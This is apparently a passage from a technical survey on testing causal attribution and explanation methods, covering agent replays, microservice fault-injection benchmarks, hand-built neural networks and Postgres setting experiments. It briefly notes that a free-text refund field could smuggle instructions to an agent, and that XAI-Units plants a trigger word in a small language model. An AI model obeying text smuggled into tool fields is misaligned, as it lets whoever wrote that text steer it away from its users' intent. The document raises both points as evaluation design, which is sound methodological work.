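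A language model can add randomness of its own, even at temperature 0, the setting at which it should always choose the most probable next word. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restored coding agents partway through a task and let the same model continue. A model with 14 billion parameters departed from its original actions in about half of the continuations, and one with 4 billion did so in over 90%. The two models ran in different compressed number formats, which Gonuguntla thinks probably explains the difference. The restored files probably did not cause the departures, since 99.99% of 11,702 repeated commands gave the same return code as before. This check is weaker than the one in the AppWorld study, because a return code shows whether a command succeeded but not what it printed.

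An engineer can deal with randomness by reusing the factual run's random draws (*common random numbers*, discussed in a later section on agents) or by averaging over many re-runs. Reusing the draws shows what the change would have done in that particular run. Averaging shows how the change affects the range of possible outcomes, and it requires an equally large set of re-runs without the change for comparison. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the engineer may not have access to the random draws, which leaves only averaging.

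### Changing only the named thing

Restoring a failed run and letting it continue gives the agent a second chance with new random draws. An agent that failed through bad luck may succeed this time whatever anyone corrects. *ReplayRCA* removes this part of the effect with a *placebo*. Suppose a diagnosis proposes to replace the agent's action $a_t$ at step $t$ with another action $a'$. The software re-executes all the recorded actions before step $t$ and verifies that every observation is the same byte for byte. It then executes $a'$ and lets the same agent continue. For the placebo it does exactly the same, except that it executes the original action $a_t$. The score is

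$$\text{score} = p(a') - p(a_t)$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of five continuations that complete the task after action $a$. If four of the five continuations succeed after the correction and one of five succeeds after the placebo, the measured effect is 60 percentage points instead of 80. Any disturbance from the restoring procedure itself affects both shares and cancels out. Five continuations are few, though, and the score for a single run can only move in steps of 20 points.

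The designers also used the placebo to select runs. They repeated the original action five times at an early step, keeping a failed run only if at most one of the continuations succeeded and a successful run only if at least four did. Of 143 candidate runs, 103 remained. When re-run without correction, the failed ones succeeded only 3.5% of the time, which makes a real repair easy to detect. The selection also limits the benchmark to failures an agent tends to repeat, leaving out those that come from bad luck.

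A replacement action can contain more than one change. For example, a refund in a back-office system has a free-text field for the reason, and a model that proposes the refund could use it to give the agent instructions for the rest of the task. The measured effect would then include the effect of those instructions. *ReplayRCA* therefore discards free-text explanations and shortens other text before executing the action.

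Researchers need similar care when they edit what an agent has read. Deleting a mistake from its history also shortens the history, and the length alone may affect the agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list a placebo for this case too, a history of the same length with harmless content. Edits to an Atari game's memory can also change more than the experimenter intends.

### States the system was built for

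Some changes put a system into a state its developers never planned for. Suppose an agent refunds the wrong order, and an experimenter wants to know whether reading about this mistake caused later ones. The experimenter rewrites the agent's history to show the correct refund and lets the agent continue, but the shop's database still contains the wrong refund. No real run could produce this combination. The agent may spend its next ten steps trying to make sense of the contradiction, and the measured effect would then come from that contradiction.

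Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe two ways to avoid this problem. The experimenter can go back to the moment before the mistake, or change the history and the database together. In either case, it helps to check whether some sequence of normal inputs leads to the changed state. Someone who edits the internal activity of a trained language model has no such sequence to check against, and may put the model into a state that never occurred in training.

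### Letting the rest of the system respond

The *total effect* of a change includes everything the system does in response. The *direct effect* is the effect when later steps are held at the values they had in the original run. A live re-run measures the total effect. An analyst who has only a log can recompute the outcome with the recorded steps held fixed, which gives the direct effect.

Suppose a service A calls a service B. In the log, B answers after 80 milliseconds and A then works for another 20, so the request takes 100. To estimate the effect of B's answer taking 50 milliseconds longer, an analyst replays the log with the longer time and gets a total of 150. But A has a timeout of 100 milliseconds, after which it calls B again. In the live system, the delayed answer would take 130 milliseconds, so the first call times out at 100. The second call takes the usual 80 and A's own work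 takes 20, for a total of 200. The true effect is therefore 100 milliseconds, twice the effect the replay gave. If A's timeout had been 500 milliseconds, the log would have been the same, but the true effect would have been 50.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) proves that no analysis of replays can close this gap in general. The paper studies adaptive learning, in which a program's choices affect the data it learns from next, as when a recommender learns from clicks on its own recommendations. Two such environments can give the same answer in every fixed-log replay, including replays of logs that never occurred, and still differ in the true effect of an intervention. An analyst may therefore be unable to determine the true effect even knowing how probable each possible continuation was in the unchanged run and what the final result would be along each one for any strength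 of the change.

The proof needs only two rounds. In round one, the learner always receives the same observation, which has weight $w$, normally 1. The learner then sets its internal state to $\theta = w - 1$. In round two, the environment returns 1 with probability $\sigma(\gamma\theta)$ and 0 otherwise, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. This value is the final result. The environment's parameter $\gamma$ determines how strongly it reacts to the learner.

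In a replay, the final result is whatever round two returned in the log, 0 or 1, for any weight $w$. Every replay therefore shows that the weight has no effect. The unchanged run gives no information about $\gamma$ either, because $\theta$ is 0 there and $\sigma(0)$ is one half for any $\gamma$. We can now make the learner ignore the first observation by setting $w$ to 0, which makes $\theta$ equal to $-1$, and run round two live.

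| γ | Average result, unchanged run | Effect by replay | Average result, live re-run | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.88 | +0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.12 | −0.38 |

In the two-service example, A's timeout corresponds to $\gamma$. An analyst may know the total time for every possible list of calls, including lists with a retry, without knowing which list a slower B would produce.

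Replay and re-run agree on average when nothing after the change depends on the learner's state, as in ordinary training on a fixed dataset. Otherwise, the effects they give can have opposite signs. Rege describes a learner that chooses between two options over two rounds, picks option 1 in the first round and gets a reward. If both options always give a reward and the second learning step has size 2, his formulas imply that giving the first reward slightly more weight lowers the final preference for option 1 by 0.02 per unit of weight in replay, and raises it by 0.25 in a re-run. The learner divides each reward by the probability of the choice that earned it. In replay, where the second choice is fixed, a learner that already leans towards option 1 gets a smaller push towards it from choosing it again, and a larger push away from it from choosing option 2. In a re-run, the learner also becomes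 more likely to choose option 1 again, which outweighs these effects. When the learning steps are small, the gap between replay and re-run shrinks with the square of the step size.

Gonuguntla measured this kind of gap in coding agents by letting a different model take over partway through a task. After an early switch, the live run followed the log for only 3% to 8% of the remaining steps. Gonuguntla also tested predicting the live result from logs of how the new model had done when it attempted the same task from the start. These predictions matched the live result in 97% to 100% of cases, but only because almost every run failed. In all five cases where either the predicted or the live result was a success, the prediction was wrong. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and the models solved at most 3% of the tasks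 on their own. But the divergence in steps was measured over hundreds of runs, and it was well above the divergence when the same model continued its own work.

An analyst can sometimes recover the true effect from a log, without a re-run. If the learner affects the future only through choices whose probabilities are known, the analyst can weight each logged run by how much the change would have altered its probability. Rege proves that this works provided that every run possible after the change was also possible before it. The method looks unpromising for agents. Gonuguntla points out that the ratios of probabilities multiply over 50 steps until a few runs carry nearly all the weight, and that one model may write commands another would almost never write.

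### Measuring the outcome by a rule

A person or model judging whether a re-run went better may give different verdicts on the same transcript, and that variation can hide a small effect. *ReplayRCA* instead uses a program that compares the final database with the expected one, down to the cent for refunds. In a test on 720 generated tasks, the program passed every attempt by a solver that knew the expected result and failed every attempt by an agent that did nothing.

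Rules can also measure the wrong thing. In the AppWorld study, the grader redirected some of the software's database connections to a different copy of the data. If the researchers had read the final state after grading, they would have compared the wrong data for ten runs. With the generator reset, the number of qualifying runs would then have fallen from 68 to 58. Keeping the original connections open fixed all ten. Gonuguntla found that a simple comparison of two runs' submitted code changes counts them as identical when both are empty. Among early switches from the smaller to the larger model, no two runs submitted the same non-empty change.

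### What a fault label records

A *microservice* system, such as one that runs a web shop, consists of many small programs (services) that call one another over a network. After a failure, diagnosis methods for these systems use measurements and logs to rank the services by how likely each is to have caused it. Researchers usually test these methods by *fault injection*, which means breaking one service on purpose and checking whether the method finds it.

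*RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides 735 failure cases from two web shops and a ticket-booking system with 12 to 64 services each. Of these cases, 375 include only measurements, and the rest also include logs and request traces. The 11 fault types include overloading a service's processor, delaying or dropping its network packets, and planting bugs such as a missing function call. For each case, the team recorded the system running normally, injected a fault and kept recording. Each label names the service and the measurement or log entry that points to the fault.

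An injected fault is a real intervention, and we know what was changed. But the label records only where the fault was injected, not how much of the failure it caused. Pham and colleagues write only that symptoms "may include" slower responses or failed requests. The traffic varied at random between 10 and 200 requests per second, so the period before the fault isn't a re-run of the period after it, and a difference between them may partly reflect a change in traffic. An overloaded service can also slow down others on the same machine. If a method ranks one of these slowed services highly, the ranking counts as an error, even if that service accounts for most of the failed requests.

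The usual score is a hit rate, the share of cases in which the labelled service is among the top $k$. On one set of faults in the ticket system, a method called TraceRCA put the labelled service first in 66% of cases, and a version of another method, RCD, did so in 9%. Whether a rate is good depends on the information a method is given. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) points out that RCAEval has faults in only five services per system, so someone who knew the five and guessed would be right 20% of the time. RCD's 9% is well below that rate, but well above the under 2% expected from guessing among all 64 services of the ticket system.

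An earlier comparison, *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference* (Pham, Ha and Zhang, 2024), tested 21 diagnosis methods on synthetic data and on the same three real systems. No method did best in every case, and results on synthetic data did not predict results on the real systems well. One of the synthetic generators creates a fault by changing the random noise of a single variable for two time steps. Overloading a processor for minutes changes many measurements at once, so it isn't surprising that a method can handle one kind of fault and fail on the other.

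Some injected faults have no visible effect. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* screened 542 cases from existing collections and kept 348. It rejected 56 because the recorded data contained no evidence of the fault, and 69 because something was wrong before the injection. A method that misses one of those 56 faults hasn't misidentified the cause of any failure. Other researchers reduce the problem by choosing where to inject faults. *TORAI* (2026) describes faults in five services per system, selected because trouble there quickly affects everything else. This makes the labels more reliable but also favours a method that simply points to important services.

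Redundancy is a common reason for a fault to have no effect. *FastFI* (2026) gives the example of a request that can get its data from a cache or a database. The request fails only if both are broken, so a collection of single faults can't include this case. Each fault has a single-addition effect of zero and a single-removal effect equal to the whole failure, as in the program that wrote to disk only when both logging options were on.

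The label may also name something an engineer would never find in a real incident. In some scenarios in ITBench, a benchmark of simulated computer incidents, the labelled cause is the record created by the fault-injection tool, which is in the data that the methods search. *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026) describes a trial that instead used the first affected service as the right answer. The method under test found that service in 8 of 12 scenarios.

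Running the system again without the fault would provide a measured effect instead of only a label. *Causely* (2026), a company's study of its own product, comes close to this. The testers planted a bug that made a payment service reject every transaction, then ran the same version of the software with and without the bug under the same traffic pattern. The bug degraded three other services. The run without it provides the comparison that RCAEval lacks, but this comparison gives only the bug's total effect. To measure how much each affected service contributed to the failure, the testers would have to repair the services one at a time, and they would still learn nothing about causes they had not thought to include.

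## Small neural networks built so that the right attribution is known

A neural network is easy to re-run because it keeps no files between runs, and with fixed weights the same input normally gives the same output. But nobody chose the weights of a trained network, so nobody knows which inputs it relies on. A researcher can avoid this problem by writing the weights by hand so that the network follows a known rule.

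A few neurons are enough to recognize a whole number, for example. The building block is

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr)$$

which is 1 when $x$ is larger than $i$ and 0 otherwise. With $i = 4$, an input of 7 gives $3 - 2 = 1$ and an input of 4 gives 0. Subtracting $I_{>5}$ from $I_{>4}$ leaves 1 only when the input is exactly 5. Three such detectors, for the red, green and blue values of a pixel, recognize one exact colour. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, built a whole image classifier from parts like these.

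### What training leaves open

Designing only the data and letting a network learn from it is less work, but the network may learn something other than what the designer intended. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on just two images. One showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and the other showed two round objects in similar places. The network classified both images correctly, even when shown only the objects near the edge, but with only the central objects it did no better than chance. An evaluator who counted both objects in each image as the right answer would have marked down an attribution that correctly ignored the centre. Because the network was trained on only two images, this result shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

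Zhou and colleagues used random labels to make a network depend on a planted mark, but this doesn't fully determine which part of the image the network uses. If one class has a watermark at the top of each image and the other has it at the bottom, a network can classify the images from the top edge alone, treating a missing mark as evidence for the other class. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept attribution to either edge, so their test can't show which one the network used.

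Other benchmarks assume that the network learned what its designers intended. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on crowded picture-book backgrounds and treats the shape as the right attribution. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a geoscience benchmark, acknowledges that a trained network only approximates the designed rule, so some mismatch always remains.

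### AttributionLab step by step

Each image in AttributionLab has a dark grey background, with red, green and blue values of 20, and four patches in different colours. Each pixel inside a patch has an even chance of taking the patch's colour or staying grey. The task is to name the colour with the most pixels. The hand-written network recognizes the four colours, counts the pixels of each and turns the counts into probabilities with a *softmax*, a function whose outputs are positive and add up to 1.

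The designers also added channels that respond to any colour other than these four and the background. These channels have random connections to the counting layers, so an unfamiliar colour disturbs the counts unpredictably. This imitates a trained network's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data.

The right answer is a mask that gives 1 to every pixel of the winning colour, −1 to every pixel of the other three colours and 0 to the background. If $a_j$ is the attribution of pixel $j$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and $g_j$ is its value in the mask, then

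$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}$$

Precision falls when a method assigns attribution to the background, and recall falls when it assigns too little to the coloured pixels. The final score, $F_1$, is the harmonic mean of the two, and a method fails if it scores below 0.5. The team also scored positive and negative pixels separately.

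| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | Approximates SHAP by passing differences in activity back through the network | Passes if signs don't count, fails on positive and on negative pixels |
| LIME | Scores whole segments of the image | Passes with two segmentation programs, fails with a third |
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | Compare the image with a baseline | Pass with the true grey background, fail with black |
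| GradCAM, IBA, ExPerturb | Produce smooth maps of positive evidence | Pass on positive pixels, the only ones they aim to find |

Integrated gradients fails with a black baseline even though black looks almost the same as this dark grey. Black activates the extra channels, whose behavior the designers chose. The result shows that a slightly wrong baseline can make integrated gradients fail, but not how much it would affect the method in a trained network. Whether a method passes also depends on the chosen threshold. With one of the two segmentation programs, LIME passes at 0.5 and fails at 0.6.

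AttributionLab can also be used to check other tests of explanation methods. The *insertion* test adds pixels in order of their scores, the *deletion* test removes them in that order, and both measure how the output changes. Zhang and colleagues ranked the explanation methods by each of these tests and by the mask. With the extra channels active, the rank correlation with the mask was 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion. Without them, it was 0.42 and 0.61. The two pairs of figures aren't directly comparable, because according to the appendix the first uses only the positive part of the mask and the second uses all of it. The rankings printed in the appendix also give different correlations from these, although they are still lower when the extra channels are active.

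The mask itself matches the measured effects in sign but not in size. Suppose the four colours have 12, 10, 5 and 3 pixels. The softmax then gives the winning colour a probability of 0.880. Turning one pixel of that colour grey lowers this probability by 0.150. Turning a pixel of the second colour grey raises it by 0.072, and a pixel of the third colour by only 0.0004. The mask gives both of these last two pixels −1, although their effects differ by a factor of 160. It shows how each pixel enters the counts, where all pixels have equal weight, and not how removing a pixel changes the final probability.

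A simpler network in the same paper counts the white pixels in a black image and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30. Its mask gives 1 to every white pixel. Removing one pixel from 61 changes the output from 1 to 0, removing one from 60 changes it from 0 to 29, and removing 30 leaves it unchanged. The researchers therefore removed pixels one at a time and checked only whether the output changed. With this scoring, the insertion and deletion tests ranked the methods in almost the same order as the mask did, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98.

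### Unit tests in XAI-Units

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests explanation methods the way programmers use unit tests, checking one small piece of behaviour at a time. Each test uses a hand-written network that does one thing. In the interaction unit, a switch $c$ changes the weight of a number $x$. In the cancellation unit, the switch removes the effect of $x$, as when a fever drug makes a normal temperature reading uninformative. Other units compute logical AND and OR.

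The expected scores come from setting inputs to a baseline, usually 0, but not always one at a time. In the interaction unit they are

$$\text{score}(x) = M(x, c) - M(0, c) \qquad\qquad \text{score}(c) = M(0, c) - M(0, 0)$$

where $M$ is the network's output. Suppose the weight of $x$ is 1 when $c = 0$ and 3 when $c = 1$, and we want to explain the output for $x = 2$ and $c = 1$, which is 6. The designed attribution is $6 - 0 = 6$ for $x$ and $0 - 0 = 0$ for $c$. But turning off $c$ alone lowers the output from 6 to 2, so its single-removal effect is 4. The designed answer and the measured effect agree about $x$ and disagree about $c$.

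The rows below show the same calculation for two other units. The cancellation example outputs $x$ when $c = 0$ and 0 when $c = 1$, and its inputs are again $x = 2$ and $c = 1$. The OR unit outputs 1 for true and −1 for false, and both its inputs are true.

| Unit | Designed attribution | Single removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction (x, c) | 6, 0 | 6, 4 | 4, 2 |
| Cancellation (x, c) | 2, −2 | 0, −2 | 1, −1 |
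| OR (two true inputs) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

None of the three designed answers matches the effects of removing one input at a time. Lee and colleagues remove $x$ first in the interaction unit and $c$ first in the cancellation unit. If they had also removed $c$ first in the interaction unit, its scores would have been 2 and 4 instead of 6 and 0. Shapley values average over both orders, so a method that computes them exactly is still scored as wrong in both units.

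Another unit tests inputs whose value of 0 carries information, such as a heart rate of 0. According to the paper, such an input should ideally get a non-zero score. But the formula in the appendix compares the input with a baseline of 0, so an input of 0 gets a designed score of 0.

The table shows mean squared errors on the hand-written networks and on ordinary networks trained to do the same tasks. It also includes DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input.

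| Method | Interaction, hand-written | Interaction, trained | Cancellation, hand-written | Cancellation, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.179 | 0.253 |

In the hand-written cancellation network, the switch pushes the gradients to zero, so gradient-based methods give no credit to either input. They are wrong to do so, because the output of 0 comes from two effects that cancel. Shapley sampling does better on cancellation and worse on interactions, where at least part of its error comes from the benchmark's choice of order. KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values, so most of its much larger error on cancellation is probably estimation error.

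To test discontinuities, XAI-Units uses a network whose output is continuous but whose slope changes abruptly. This network wasn't built to have a known attribution, so Lee and colleagues measured how much an explanation changes when the input changes very slightly. On the hand-written network, this change was about 1.9 for the gradient-based methods and 0.8 for Shapley sampling. On trained networks, it rose to 17.9 for integrated gradients but only to 1.0 for Shapley sampling.

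The most useful failure was a software error in the DeepLIFT implementation in Captum, a popular library. In one unit, some inputs add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't affect the probabilities and should get zero attribution. Captum's DeepLIFT gave them a mean squared attribution of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a misplaced normalization step, and moving it reduced the error to zero.

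XAI-Units also includes a small language model trained to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contains the word "Bumfuzzle". In an aggressively tuned version of the model, a method that removes words one at a time attributed the answer entirely to that word and scored 1.000. In a more gently tuned version, it scored 0.078. Because this method reports the measured effect of each removal, the low score suggests that other words in the prompt also affected the answer, not that the method was wrong.

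### Classes defined by logic

In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) wrote an image classifier whose classes depend on small patterns at fixed positions. One class requires a pattern in a certain place, another requires exactly one of two patterns, and another requires that a pattern be missing from four places. An AND neuron adds its two inputs and subtracts 1, so it responds only when both are on.

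The team determined the right attribution by tracing credit back from the output. An AND passes full credit to both inputs, and an OR divides it among the inputs that are on. When two inputs are on, the AND rule gives the effect of removing each input alone and the OR rule gives the Shapley values, so this standard also mixes two kinds of effect.

Integrated gradients scored 0.94 and LIME 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1 that takes signs into account. GradCAM highlighted every copy of a pattern, including those in places the class ignores. For the class that requires exactly one of two patterns, the team wanted an explanation to show both the present pattern and the missing one, but only three of 14 methods did so even partly. No method fully explained the class defined by missing patterns. Removal tests can't detect such a cause either, because there is nothing to remove. An evaluator would have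 to add the pattern and see whether the class changes.

In *BEAM* (2027, presented at a conference in August 2026), Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues extend the approach to vision transformers, networks that relate patches of an image to one another. They report the same failures and a gap in accuracy between positive and negative pixels. In the earlier work, SmoothGrad showed this gap, with a precision of about 0.70 on positive pixels and 0.47 on negative ones.

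### The argument over realism

The designers of these networks acknowledge that the networks are unlike trained ones. AttributionLab's main defence is that an explanation method is usually meant to work on any network of a certain kind, so one failure is enough to refute that claim, though a pass doesn't prove it. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, add that typical neural networks contain more interactions than their own test models. They scored five methods on 2,000 random formulas, and the errors grew with the number of inputs and interactions. To avoid dividing credit within an interaction, they added up a method's scores for the inputs involved and compared only the sum. In the interaction example above, 6 and 0 would score the same as 4 and 2.

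The logical defence is sound, but it refutes a broader claim than most users need. Someone with one trained network wants to know whether the method works on that network, and the XAI-Units results give reason to doubt that tests on hand-written networks can show this. Integrated gradients' error on trained cancellation networks was about a third of its error on the hand-written one. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients vanish. Its perfect score on hand-written interaction networks didn't carry over to trained ones either, though some of the new error arises because the trained networks only approximate the rule.

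Rankings of methods are even less likely to carry over. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 methods on eight kinds of image network and found that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably hold for transformers. If rankings differ this much between trained networks, a ranking from a hand-written network is weak evidence of how the methods would rank on any trained one.

A failure on a simple network is much more informative when someone can trace it to the method itself. The error in Captum would affect any network to which the same code applies. GradCAM averages the maps of a late layer, so it will highlight irrelevant copies of a pattern in any network that filters them out after that layer. The failure caused by vanishing gradients depends on how the network is built, and it was smaller after training.

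In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) use trained networks instead of hand-written weights and measure the effect of removing a single part of an image. They build on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds in which a wing or beak can be missing. The training data include incomplete birds, so the network has been trained on the kind of picture that a removal produces. The network doesn't have to be accurate, because they measure how the removal changes its output, whether or not that output is correct.

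For tables of numbers, the team lowers one input by a single step out of 100 and takes the change in output as that input's true importance. This keeps the input within the range seen in training, but the measure is close to a derivative, so, like a saliency map, it can miss an input's importance where the output is flat. Their example network decides almost perfectly whether a weighted sum exceeds 0.6. Far from that threshold, one step should hardly change the output, so all three inputs would get a true importance near zero even though together they determine the answer.

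## Database, Java and web software with every setting tried

Unlike a hand-written network, ordinary software has no right answer designed into it, but people already use it. Anyone can change the settings of Postgres, a popular database program, and run the same query as often as they like.

*Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* (Garant and Jensen, 2016) describes how David Jensen's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst measured the effects of settings in three real systems. The group ran thousands of database queries, Java programs and web requests, each under every combination of a few chosen settings.

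### Three systems and their settings

The group calls each query, program or request a *subject* and the settings *treatments*. *Covariates* are features of the subject that no setting can affect, such as the length of a query. With $n$ subjects and $k$ settings that are each on or off, there are $n \cdot 2^k$ combinations to run.

| | Postgres | Java | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A database query | An open-source project | A request to a website |
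| Number of subjects | 11,252 | 473 | 4,350 |
| Settings | Indexes, page-cost estimate, working memory | Compiler optimization, debugging symbols, garbage collection, code obfuscation | Mobile or desktop browser, proxy server, compression |
| Combinations run | 90,016 | 7,568 | 34,800 |
| Outcomes | Runtime, blocks read from disk and from temporary memory, blocks found in the cache | Test time, memory use, compile time, code size | Response time, page size, number of HTML tags |
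| Covariates | Length, year, author's other queries, tables and their rows, joins, groupings, rows returned | Size of the code and its tests, number of comments | Type of web server |

The Postgres queries came from a public site where people search the data of Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. The group collected 29,375 popular queries, rewrote them for Postgres where it could, and kept those that ran. An *index* is a sorted list that lets the database find a row without reading the whole table. To help decide whether to use an index, Postgres uses the page-cost estimate, which is how slow it is to jump around on the disk compared with reading in order. The number of rows returned is known only after the query has run, but it still counts as a covariate because the database never changes and no setting alters the answer to a query.

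Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019), in *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, give four reasons for using such software. Other people wrote it for other purposes, so researchers testing a method can't shape the answers to suit it. Its results vary a little from run to run, as real measurements do. Its settings are natural things to intervene on. An experimenter can also return it to the same state and try a different combination of settings.

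The group tried to start every run from the same state, since a query can run faster the second time because its data are still in memory, whatever the settings. It limited Postgres to 128 kilobytes of shared memory, which left little room for caching. It also deleted compiled Java files between runs, took steps to avoid cached web pages, and ran several trials of each experiment. Of the three experiments, the web one had the least control over the starting state, because the servers belong to other people and may be busier for one request than for the next.

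The selection of subjects also limits the results. Only 473 of 2,500 Java projects compiled and ran without help, and Gentzel and colleagues counted any query that took over 30 seconds as a failure. That rule may have removed some of the queries that an index helps most. They accept these limits because they need real effects to test methods against and make no claim about databases in general.

The most useful feature of the design for explanations is that each Postgres query has eight measured states, as many as the program with three switches. One can therefore calculate each setting's single-removal effect, single-addition effect and Shapley value for any query directly from its runtimes, averaged over the trials. The three measures probably differ for some queries, since the page-cost estimate, for example, matters less when there is no index to choose.

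### Turning an experiment into a log

Engineers usually have only a log in which each query ran once, under settings that somebody chose for a reason. For instance, an administrator might give more memory to queries that return many rows, so the queries with more memory would differ from the rest in more than memory.

The group imitates such a log by hiding most of its data, a procedure called *biased subsampling*. For each query, it keeps one combination of settings, chosen with probabilities that depend on a covariate (for Postgres, the number of rows returned). The researchers give the method under test only this sample and use the full experiment to work out the true effects.

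The bias follows the logistic function $\sigma$ from Rege's example, and $\beta$ controls its strength. The covariate gives each query a sign $s$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and a setting is on with probability $\sigma(\beta s)$. With $\beta = 0$ every query has an even chance, as in a randomized experiment. With $\beta = 1$ the chances are 73% for $s = +1$ and 27% for $s = -1$, and with $\beta = 3$ they are 95% and 5%.

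Gentzel and colleagues illustrate the full experiment with a table of four subjects and one setting. The last column below is the difference between the two outcomes.

| Subject | Covariate | Outcome, setting off | Outcome, setting on | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.33 | 0.96 | −0.37 |
| 2 | B | 1.89 | 0.54 | −1.35 |
| 3 | A | 1.02 | 0.99 | −0.03 |
| 4 | A | 1.35 | 1.12 | −0.23 |

The true mean effect is $-1.98/4 = -0.495$. If an administrator turns the setting on only for subjects with covariate B, the log contains 0.54 for subject 2 and 1.33, 1.02 and 1.35 for the others, whose mean is 1.233. The difference between the two groups is $0.54 - 1.233 = -0.693$, which overstates the mean effect by 40%.

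No analysis of this log could correct the error, because the log contains no B subject with the setting off and no A subject with it on. The sampling uses probabilities instead of a fixed rule to avoid this problem. With many more subjects and a moderate bias, both kinds of subject would appear under both settings. An analyst could then estimate the effect separately for A (−0.21 on average) and B (−1.35) and weight each estimate by how common that kind of subject is, which gives −0.495 again.

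*How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods* (Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen, 2020) extends the procedure to randomized trials on people. The researchers draw a biased treatment for each participant and keep the participant only if the trial happened to assign that treatment, which leaves about half the data when the two groups are equally large. Since each participant received only one treatment, a trial can provide a true average effect but not one for any single person. Running software under every setting provides both, and explaining one slow query requires the individual effect.

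### Scoring a causal model by its predictions

The group built these data to test *causal models*, graphs whose arrows show what affects what. For example, an arrow from working memory to runtime means changing the working memory changes the runtime. Several algorithms learn such graphs from logs. Researchers usually scored the learned graphs by *structural Hamming distance*, the number of arrows someone would have to add, remove or reverse to get the right graph.

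Counting arrows treats a strong effect and a negligible one alike. Garant and Jensen instead compare what a model predicts for an intervention with what the intervention does, using the *total variation distance*:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{o} \bigl|P(O = o \mid do(T = t)) - \hat P(O = o \mid do(T = t))\bigr|$$

Here $P$ is the true distribution of the outcome $O$ and $\hat P$ is the model's prediction. Suppose that with an index a query is fast, medium or slow with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The distance is $\tfrac12(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2$, on a scale from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 when no outcome has positive probability under both distributions.

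In an example by Garant and Jensen, a variable equals $V_1 + 0.1V_2$ plus noise. A model that omits the arrow from $V_1$ and a model that omits the arrow from $V_2$ each have a structural Hamming distance of 1 from the true model. When the omitted cause is set to 2, the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions is 0.68 for the model missing the $V_1$ arrow and 0.08 for the model missing the $V_2$ arrow.

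The choice of score also changed the conclusions about real software. Garant and Jensen started from graphs with the right arrows between settings and outcomes, then either gave one setting superfluous arrows to every outcome or removed all of its arrows. For the Java programs, the median structural distance was 3 with superfluous arrows and 2 with missing ones, so missing arrows looked like the smaller mistake. But the median total variation distance, summed over all pairs of settings and outcomes, was 0.17 with superfluous arrows and 0.41 with missing ones. Across all three systems, this median was about two to six times as large with missing arrows as with superfluous ones. The total variation distances were calculated against a model with the right arrows fitted to biased samples, not against the raw measurements.

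Interventions were also harder to predict in real software than in most of the artificial data researchers had been using. On Postgres, the best of three learning algorithms predicted the effects of interventions less accurately than the worst did on any artificial dataset of matching size. In 2019, Gentzel and colleagues tried to make artificial data more realistic by fitting a causal model to the software data and generating new data from it. For the web requests, some of the algorithms kept their relative performance ranking on the new data, but for Postgres the ranking changed substantially. A researcher who chose an algorithm for Postgres by testing on artificial data modelled on it could therefore have picked the wrong one.

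Real data don't always separate good methods from bad ones. The 2020 comparison used 37 datasets to test seven methods for estimating average effects. Most of the methods did about equally well on the data from software and randomized trials, and the large differences appeared on datasets with invented outcomes. The team suspects that the invented outcomes depend on the inputs in more complicated ways than outcomes in real systems do.

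Tests of this kind were rare at the time. For the 2019 paper, the team surveyed 111 papers on causal modelling from major AI conferences and workshops between 2014 and 2018. Of the 91 that included some evaluation, 50 used structural scores and 13 used interventional effects. Only 6 combined interventional effects with data from a real system.

### Two explainers on the Postgres data

*Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning* (Sharma, Mirzan and colleagues, 2020) uses the Postgres data to test which of two explanation methods better explains why a computing job ran slower than usual. Microsoft had built a tool called Griffon for this task.

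They trained a random forest of 200 decision trees to predict the logarithm of a query's runtime from its settings and covariates. *TreeInterpreter*, which Griffon uses, follows a query down each tree and credits the feature tested at each branch with the resulting change in the average prediction. SHAP's *TreeExplainer* computes Shapley values instead of crediting features in the order the tree tests them.

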